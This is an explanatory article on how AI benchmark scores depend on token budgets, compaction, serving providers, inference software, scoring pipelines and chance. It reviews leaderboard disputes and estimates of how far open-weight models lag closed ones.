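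Extra tokens don't help every model at hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a negligible gain for one model on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet levelled off because it could get no further, and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps.

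### Why larger budgets favour newer models

At the largest budgets, newer models generally scored higher. The rank correlation between release date and score was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, where 1 would mean every newer model beat every older one. It was 0.87 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath but only 0.07 on HealthBench. The newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. On some benchmarks they also needed fewer tokens per solution.

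A small token budget hides these gains because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take that person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. AISI also estimates that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the larger budget. A budget that seemed large enough for last year's models can therefore make this year's look only slightly better.

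A model's size may have a different effect from its age. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models 50 million tokens each on a packing puzzle. The larger models levelled off earlier and did not climb more steeply. Their results also varied less between attempts, so the smaller models had more to gain from taking the best of several. This was a single task, but McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts than older ones.

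### How two curves can cross

Changing the token budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose that with a million tokens, model P scores 40% and model Q scores 30%, but each tenfold increase in tokens adds 6 points to P's score and 18 to Q's. With ten million tokens, Q would lead by 48% to 46%.

| Tokens per attempt | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34% | 12% |
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 46% | 48% |
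| 100 million | 52% | 66% |

The curves cross at about 6.8 million tokens. A tester with a 5-million-token limit would report that P is stronger, and one with a 10-million-token limit would report that Q is. Neither tester would see that Q is improving three times as fast, though two points on each curve would have been enough to show it.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) found that some model rankings reversed when the token budget changed, though they tested small open-weight models with budgets of at most 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62% with 256 tokens, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 92%, followed by Qwen-3 32B at 80%.

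Some of the reversals occurred because answers reached the token limit before they were finished. On competition mathematics with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS led when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished. Both rankings are valid, but the first is more useful to someone who must work within that limit, and the second to someone who can raise it. Some other apparent reversals, including the last one on GPQA's science questions, were too small to distinguish from chance.

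### Working past the context window

The token budgets in these experiments are far larger than any of the models' context windows. This is possible partly because the harness resends the history at every step, and the resent tokens count toward the budget each time. An agent that sends 100,000 tokens of history at each of 100 steps has used 10 million tokens without filling a 200,000-token window.

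Longer sessions need compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier parts of the history. On the main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens for every model, including models with million-token windows. This makes the advertised window matter much less, because no model uses more than about 130,000 tokens of it at once.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, but it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window is 400,000. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the trigger at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with it at 260,000 or more, where it matched the other two models. The three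 models could therefore look equal or far apart depending on a setting that few readers would think to check. The test used only three papers, with two runs of each configuration.

The quality of the summaries also matters. GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its summaries, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 points by training it on sessions with compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures summary quality separately by having different models write the summary and the same agent finish the task.

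Benchmarks may make compaction look safer than it is. Their goals are fixed and the agent's work stays in files, so the agent can reread most of what the summary leaves out. Instructions given only in conversation are lost if the summary omits them. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Compaction also fails when an answer depends on nearly all of the input. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a task of this kind. A large context window is still valuable for such tasks if the model can use it.

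### What an equal budget could mean

Most tokens in a long session are resent history, which providers can process cheaply because they store the results of earlier steps. A limit on total tokens therefore penalises agents that take many short steps. The US government's testers use weighted tokens instead, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

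Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model receives it. Two invented sessions show the effect:

| | Many short steps | A few long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Unique input | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Total input | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| All tokens | 10,100,000 | 900,000 |
| Weighted tokens | 346,000 | 421,500 |

By the plain count, the first session used 11 times as much as the second. By CAISI's count, it used less.

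The weights resemble prices, but no single set of weights can match every provider's prices. CAISI counts a new input token as 25% of an output token and a re-sent one as 2%. At the prices in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, new and re-sent input tokens cost about 17% and 1.7% as much as output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, and 50% and 0.4% as much for DeepSeek. The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. On tasks that both solved, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

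A ranking based on equal tokens can reverse when the models are compared at equal spending. In the example of P and Q, suppose Q's tokens cost three times as much as P's. For the price of 10 million tokens from P, a buyer gets 3.3 million from Q, and P leads by 46% to 39%. The curves now cross when P has about 35 million tokens. That point will move whenever either company changes its prices.

Comparing models at equal time gives different results again. Sun and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 Terra at its lowest effort and reran only the failed tasks at the highest. Compared with using the highest effort throughout, this saved 4.8% on the provider's bill, or 19.5% when they also counted the user's waiting time at the average US wage. Comparing models at equal computation would be fairest for some research questions, but a token from a larger model generally takes more computation, and outsiders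 don't know the sizes of most closed models.

Unequal token budgets can be fair if more tokens would no longer improve any model's performance. In a 2025 evaluation, METR gave two versions of DeepSeek-R1 8 million tokens per run and other DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million. It expected more tokens not to help any of them substantially except Qwen2.5-72B, which it had trouble running for longer because the provider's service was unreliable.

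A buyer should compare models at equal cost, including the value of any time someone spends waiting. The best evidence of which model is stronger is a pair of curves showing score against token budget, extended until both are nearly flat. If testers also published output, unique input and total input tokens separately, readers could convert the results to whichever budget they care about.

### Retries with an answer key

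An objection to McFadyen and colleagues' protocol is that people seldom use models this way. Someone who asks a difficult medical or historical question can't tell the model whether each answer was right, and would not read hundreds of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points to the score when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because an attempt counted as solved if any submission was right, although neither the model nor a user would have known which one to trust.

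McFadyen and colleagues partly accept this. When they scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. But larger budgets also helped without feedback. Between the usual budget and the largest one, scores on FrontierMath rose 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

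The objection is much weaker when the task provides its own feedback. A programmer can run the tests, a mathematician can use a proof checker, and an attacker can see whether an intrusion worked. Generous retries are therefore reasonable in tests of dangerous abilities, and they can also help ordinary users who have a reliable check. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, retrying each low-effort failure once at high effort gave GPT-5.6 Sol a success rate of 89%, compared with 83% at a fixed high setting, and cost 17% less.

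## Why the same model gets different scores in different hands

Two testers who publish different scores for one model name may both have done careful work. The gap between them can come from any of four causes:

- **Different models.** The testers ran different versions that share a name.
- **Different settings.** They ran the same version but with different prompts, budgets, scoring rules or editions of the test.
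- **Faulty serving.** The company or software running the model cut off its answers or ignored an instruction. Test software can have similar faults.
- **Chance.** The same test gives a different result when somebody repeats it.

Averaging many runs reduces the effect of chance but not of the other three causes. Those three produce most of the very large gaps, while chance can account for many gaps of a few points.

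### Providers that serve the same weights differently

Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs, and the scores differed between providers for every model. It found these faults, among others:

- Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers that had not reached the token limit.
- Three providers had lower output limits than they advertised, and cut answers short even when Epoch had requested more.
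- Several rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, especially for GLM-4.6, which was then new.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss 120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Anyone who relied on that last result would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss. Output limits can also lead to wrong conclusions. The model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch had to drop the providers that allowed fewer.

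Epoch retried each failed request up to three times, then counted it as a wrong answer. If a model would get 80% of the questions right but its provider never answers 10% of them, the score is:

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

The missing 8 points reflect the service rather than the model. Epoch normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores on its own benchmark pages. It also found that providers served new models noticeably worse than established ones, so the first independent scores for an open-weight model may be too low.

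A model's score can depend on the programming interface as well as the provider. MiniMax claims a 23-point gain from using its own interface, by far the largest claim of this kind. Some interfaces don't return a model's earlier reasoning to it at the next step, which could explain a gain that large on a benchmark of long conversations. But MiniMax has a commercial interest in its own interface, and OpenAI reports a gain of no more than 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

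### Moonshot's checks on other companies

Moonshot AI has a similar interest, because it sells access to its Kimi models and competes with other providers that serve the same weights. It has also published the most detailed comparison of these providers, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. In November 2025, it sent 4,000 requests to each provider and compared the responses with those of its own service. One measure was the share of tool calls whose arguments had the required format.

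For the September version of Kimi K2, five outside providers got every call right, while four others scored between 72% and 73%. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, which scored 76% and 73%. Such similar failure rates suggest a shared fault in standard software more than separate decisions to save money. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect results, supports this explanation. It recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

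Moonshot advises providers to add software that forces each call into the required format, since a model generating one token at a time may leave out a field. With that software, the calls will be valid however often the model would have made an error without it, so the perfect scores don't show that the model itself never makes mistakes.

Invalid calls can do a lot of damage in long tasks. With Kimi K2 Thinking, 87% of the calls were valid in vLLM. If errors were independent and the harness allowed no second try, the chance of ten valid calls in a row would be:

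0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

The second measure was whether the model chose to use a tool on the same requests as it did in Moonshot's service. Groq's calls were all valid, but its similarity score was 70%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the average score was 84%, so a provider could fall well short of 100% by chance alone.

In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced this test with a broader one. According to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores users reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next token. Moonshot now enforces the correct settings on its own service, but it still found widespread differences between its service and others. The new test includes long mathematical answers because short answers can hide memory faults and the effects of rounding the weights.

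### Different software on the same machine

Providers differ in many ways at once, so their results can't show how much the inference software (the program that loads the weights and generates text) contributes. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested this directly. They ran five models in six programs on one type of chip, with the same prompts, and had the model always choose the most probable token. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in percent:

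| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

The DeepSeek model's 16.6-point spread is the largest in the experiment, and the two Qwen models hardly vary.

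Small differences can come from arithmetic. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, that change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Reasoning models write long answers, which gives them more chances to diverge.

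Arithmetic probably doesn't explain the 16.6 points, though, because Ollama is built on llama.cpp and the two still differ by more than 16 points on this model. Pape and colleagues also traced differences to each program's default rules for adjusting token probabilities. Ollama often applies a penalty for repeating tokens. This could hurt a model that has to repeat numbers while it works, but it wouldn't explain why the Qwen models were unaffected.

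Pape and colleagues compared the ranking of the five models in each program with their ranking in transformers, the reference program, and found the same order in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where LMDeploy put the DeepSeek model ahead of Qwen3 4B by half a point, or one question out of 198. Most of the models were far apart in strength, so the result is weaker evidence that rankings hold between closely matched models.

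In August 2026 a second team separated the software's effect from the effect of its default settings. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, ran three small models in five programs. They measured how much the scores varied between programs, first with identical settings and no random choice of tokens, then with each program's defaults:

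0.00074 ÷ 0.00190 ≈ 39%

On this estimate, about 39% of the variation between programs remains when a tester matches all the settings. The other 61% comes from random choice and defaults, some of which differ widely. For example, vLLM stops after 16 tokens by default, the Hugging Face programs stop after 20, and Ollama has no limit.

The 39% is a share of the disagreement between programs and does not measure how large that disagreement is. With identical settings, the scores of Google's Gemma model never differed from those in the reference program by more than 1 point on average, while those of Meta's Llama differed by 5.5 points in Ollama. All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Masoudian and colleagues did not test whether the effect changes with model size.

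### The Gemini app's one-million-token window

A product can also give users less of a model than the specification states. Google advertises a context window of up to one million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, on the paid Pro and Ultra plans of its Gemini app. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints in June that the app lost track of conversations far sooner. One user accepted that the app could take in a huge file with the first message, but estimated that it then retained only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. That would be 1.6% of the advertised figure.

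A user inferred the estimate from the app's behaviour. A model may stop following an instruction because the app no longer sends it, because a summary left it out, or because the model fails to use text still in its window. Other users reported that Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, offered the full window, which suggests the app is responsible. Google had not answered Simons's questions when the article appeared.

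### Faults in turning answers into scores

A model can give a good answer and still get no credit for it. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in September with ten models. They found 15 kinds of problem in how the benchmarks prompt models, collect answers and score them. Three of the worst cases were these:

- RedSage-Bench told the model's software to stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so it never gave an answer. Removing the rule and allowing enough tokens raised its score by 85.9 points.
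- SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed. The scorer looked for answer letters in the error messages, found a few by accident and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.
- On one part of CTI-Bench, the scorer could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and the benchmark ignored the rest, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gave 0.2%. With a repaired set-up it scored 70.9%.

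A tester who looked at the raw answers would have caught these faults. Disagreements between two reasonable methods are harder to settle. On RedSage-Bench's multiple-choice questions, a tester can let the model write an answer and look for the letter of the chosen option, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% by the first method and 59.2% by the second, while Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and 86.6%. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by about 40 points under the first method and trails by about 27 under the second, and few readers of the scores would know about the choice of method.

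Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models in one standard set-up. Nine of them moved up or down by at least three places on at least one benchmark. When the team resampled the questions, each of those moves kept its direction at least 97.7% of the time, so chance in the selection of questions doesn't explain them.

Typical effects were much smaller than those in the headline cases. Where the rule for extracting answers mattered, the median difference was 1.3 points, and for the two multiple-choice methods it was 2.8 points. The standard set-up also depends on judgement, since it uses another language model to read the answers. The team acknowledges that other choices would be defensible.

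### Twenty-three runs of one benchmark

Even an identical set-up can produce very different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require tools, with nothing changed between runs. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The range of 18.9 points sounds worse than it is, because a range grows as people add runs. The standard deviation is more useful. If every task were a separate lottery with a 69.4% chance of success, it would be:

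√(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95) ≈ 4.7 points

Most benchmarks should vary less than this, since a model will solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, but LiveMCPBench varied slightly more. Two single runs of the same system would typically differ by 7.6 points (5.4 × √2). To detect a true 3-point difference between two models with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 26 runs of each.

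Part of this variation comes from the agent, which may take different steps each time. The rest comes from the grader. For every task, a language model writes a new list of what the agent should have achieved and judges the attempt against it, so the same work could pass under one list and fail under another. Vaghasiya and colleagues could not separate the two sources, which would require grading the same attempts repeatedly.

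Repeating a test also can't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. Three experts reviewed 496 results from four tool benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them. In one task, the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but it failed because the grader required 1628, which included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues use such errors to argue for their own benchmark, but readers can check this one by adding the two prices.

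### LLaMA and Falcon on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, ranked Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, above Meta's larger LLaMA-65B on MMLU. LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the leaderboard, but Meta had published a score of 63.4%, and users wanted to know which score was wrong.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three versions of the test were in circulation. All used the same questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, but they scored the answers differently:

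- The original version, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D.
- Stanford's version, HELM, let the model produce its most probable next token and checked whether it was the right letter.
- The version from the research group EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

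The third method can favour short answers. Suppose the right answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and a wrong one has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The wrong answer scores higher, because 0.5² is 0.25 while 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If the tester averages over the number of tokens, the right answer scores higher.

Hugging Face ran the same models through all three versions. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

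| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Of these four models, Falcon-40B ranked first by EleutherAI's method, which compares full answers, and third by the other methods. EleutherAI's method also helped weak models such as Falcon-7B, which scored 35% with it. Falcon-7B did little better than guessing when it had to choose a letter, perhaps because it had not learned to connect the letters with the options.

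Both sides explained their choices in a public thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. The person who had run MMLU for the LLaMA paper described ending the prompt with "Answer:" and looking for a letter, as in the original test. Someone from the EleutherAI side replied that scoring the text was closer to normal practice in the field. This person wrote that the choice shouldn't matter, and "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". Hugging Face's results show that the leaderboard's order did change, although another participant had argued that it would hold because every model got the same prompt.

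LLaMA's supporters largely won the dispute. EleutherAI's contributors changed their version to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the whole leaderboard. One user also blamed a fault in how the old software split LLaMA's text into tokens, so different settings may not have been the only cause.

A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described several issues that made published MMLU scores hard to compare, and introduced a leaderboard that shows every prompt and answer. Hugging Face has since archived the Open LLM Leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models.

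### Charts that compare different numbers of attempts

Developers have sometimes compared models tested under different settings in their own announcements. In December 2023, Google reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini's result came from sampling 32 answers to each question, while GPT-4's came from one answer after five examples. Google's technical report also scored both models under each method, and the ranking depended on which method was used. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with one answer each, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 samples each.

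In February 2025 xAI compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics competition. Grok's highest scores came from a majority vote over 64 answers, and the chart left out o3-mini's score by the same method. O3-mini at high effort scored higher than Grok when only first answers were counted. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

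OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. Within a month, people were questioning the result because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the problems and the solutions for all but a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the access. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained o3 on the problems, but it made o3's score harder for outsiders to trust.

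When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% on Epoch's own test. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December. Epoch suggested that the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation, or tested on a different set of problems. The December set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

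The change of problems can't explain all of it. If o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, it solved 29. Even if all 29 had been among the original 180, its score on that set would have been:

29 ÷ 180 ≈ 16%

If the new set kept all the old problems, at least 9 points of the difference come from the model, the harness and the computation.

OpenAI said it had changed the model. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed, everyday use and lower running costs. Results on another benchmark, the ARC-AGI puzzles, support this account. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, had tested the December version and reported that OpenAI confirmed the released one was a different model. According to The Decoder, the December version scored 76% with low computation and 88% with high, while the released version scored 41% at its low setting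 and 53% at medium.

OpenAI's announcement had also included a second, lower score for o3, at or below 10%, which fits Epoch's result. So the 25% was probably a real score, but for a version and an amount of computation that customers couldn't buy. People who chose o3 because of that score were misled by the shared name, whatever OpenAI intended.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417, which put the model second. A note in the announcement said the rating belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". The version people could download was different.

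The Arena's operators said that Meta's reading of their rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the models' answers, tightened the rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it often experimented with custom versions. It also denied a rumour that it had trained on test questions, and blamed some users' poor results on providers that had not yet set the model up properly. Such setup problems may well have affected those users, but the ranking fell from second to 32nd because the downloadable version was a different model from the one first tested.

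Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's problem went beyond one model. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A developer could do this and publish only the best result. The team also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

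Picking the highest-rated of many versions inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions, the top one will on average score about two standard errors too high. If the standard error is 8 rating points, the gain is about 16 points, enough to turn an even match into an expected 52% of votes. New votes on the chosen version would remove this gain, but not the advantage of having found a version whose style voters prefer.

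The Arena disputed the paper's figures, including the share of open models, and its simulation of how much private testing helps. It argued that any developer could submit several versions, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It rejected the proposal to publish scores for all private versions, saying that the public can't check an unreleased model. But it agreed to change how it chooses which models to show voters. Private testing continued, so an Arena rating may still belong to the best of several versions that a developer tested privately.

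The nearest equivalent in 2026 concerns DeepSeek V4, whose developer and US government testers published differing results.

### Where developers' scores hold up

Independent testers often confirm the scores that developers publish. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that developers' scores match those from independent runs, although nearly everyone uses a different prompt. Four widely used versions of the test differ in their instructions, answer labels and temperature, which ranges from 0 to 1.

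Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores from repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the test has only 198 questions. At a score of 77%, one run has a standard error of 3 points, so two runs would have to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A real 4-point drop caused by a prompt could easily have gone unnoticed. But Epoch's result does make an effect of 15 or 20 points very unlikely, and LLaMA lost about that much on MMLU in 2023.

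GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark can be, with no tools and no second model to grade the answers. According to Epoch, current reasoning models seldom misunderstand its prompts, whereas earlier models were more sensitive to the wording. Developers' scores on tests like this are therefore reasonably safe to compare when the gap is larger than chance would produce and the providers served the models correctly. On agent benchmarks, testers choose many more settings, so a match between two independent scores is much stronger evidence.

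## How far do open-weight models lag behind closed ones?

Estimates of the capability lag made in 2026 range from two to ten months. The shorter estimates come mostly from public benchmarks and general indexes, and the longer ones mostly from private tests and long agent tasks. Some of the disagreement arises only because analysts use different start and end dates to measure the lag.

### Why governments ask

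The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, therefore treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model.

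The US government also has a competitive interest. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the US strategy of leading through frontier models could lose ground to a cheaper, open alternative. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* mentions possible risks to national security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't yet cover open models.

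### The estimates side by side

CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, each match an open-weight model with older closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates based on its general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis. Another comparison covers 17 benchmarks and separates private tests from public ones.

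| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Harness and budget | Provider | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in 5 domains | ReAct; 0.5M or 1M weighted tokens on agent tasks | CAISI's own servers | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks in 4 domains | ReAct; mostly the same budgets | CAISI's own servers | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
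| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Harness not stated; 5 attempts of 2.5M tokens | Not the developers' services | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attacks | Harness not stated; 100M tokens | Not the developers' services | Just under 7 months, and over 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General index | Varied | Varied | 4 months |
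| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Varied | Varied | 6 to 7 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Leading models | 8 private, 9 public | Varied | Often third parties for private tests | 8 to 10 months private, 4 to 6 public |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Set by Artificial Analysis | Set by Artificial Analysis | 93 days |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind closed models include 5 months, more than 7 months and about 8 months. DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of about 2 months, since in them the model performs on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

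### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. CAISI wrote one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private.

CAISI then ran V4 on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was working properly. These are some of the scores, in percent:

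| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

To combine the scores, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is:

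p = σ(θ − δ)

σ is the S-shaped function from Epoch AI's index, but here every question has its own difficulty and there is no separate slope for each benchmark. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The five domains count equally, as do the benchmarks within each domain.

The formula makes it simple to compare two models. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and for this function they equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same question gives:

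e^(θ₁ − δ) ÷ e^(θ₂ − δ) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The difficulty cancels, so the ratio is the same for every question. CAISI converts θ to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800:

3^((1260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 12.5 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a question that V4 gets right half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that V4 gets right 10% of the time. CAISI's later reports describe the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the ratio about 14, though the difference is probably due to rounding.

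An odds ratio of 12.5 on each question gives a smaller ratio between average scores, because a benchmark mixes questions that both models nearly always solve with others that neither can. On the hacking benchmark in the table, 71% against 32% is an odds ratio of only about 5. Suppose V4 has success rates of 99%, 50% and 1% on three equal groups of questions, for an average of 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on every question, GPT-5.5 would average only 68%.

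The last step is to convert points into time. V4's 800 points put it close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, is equivalent to about two weeks. Random variation in the answers therefore affects the estimated lag much less than the choice of tests does.

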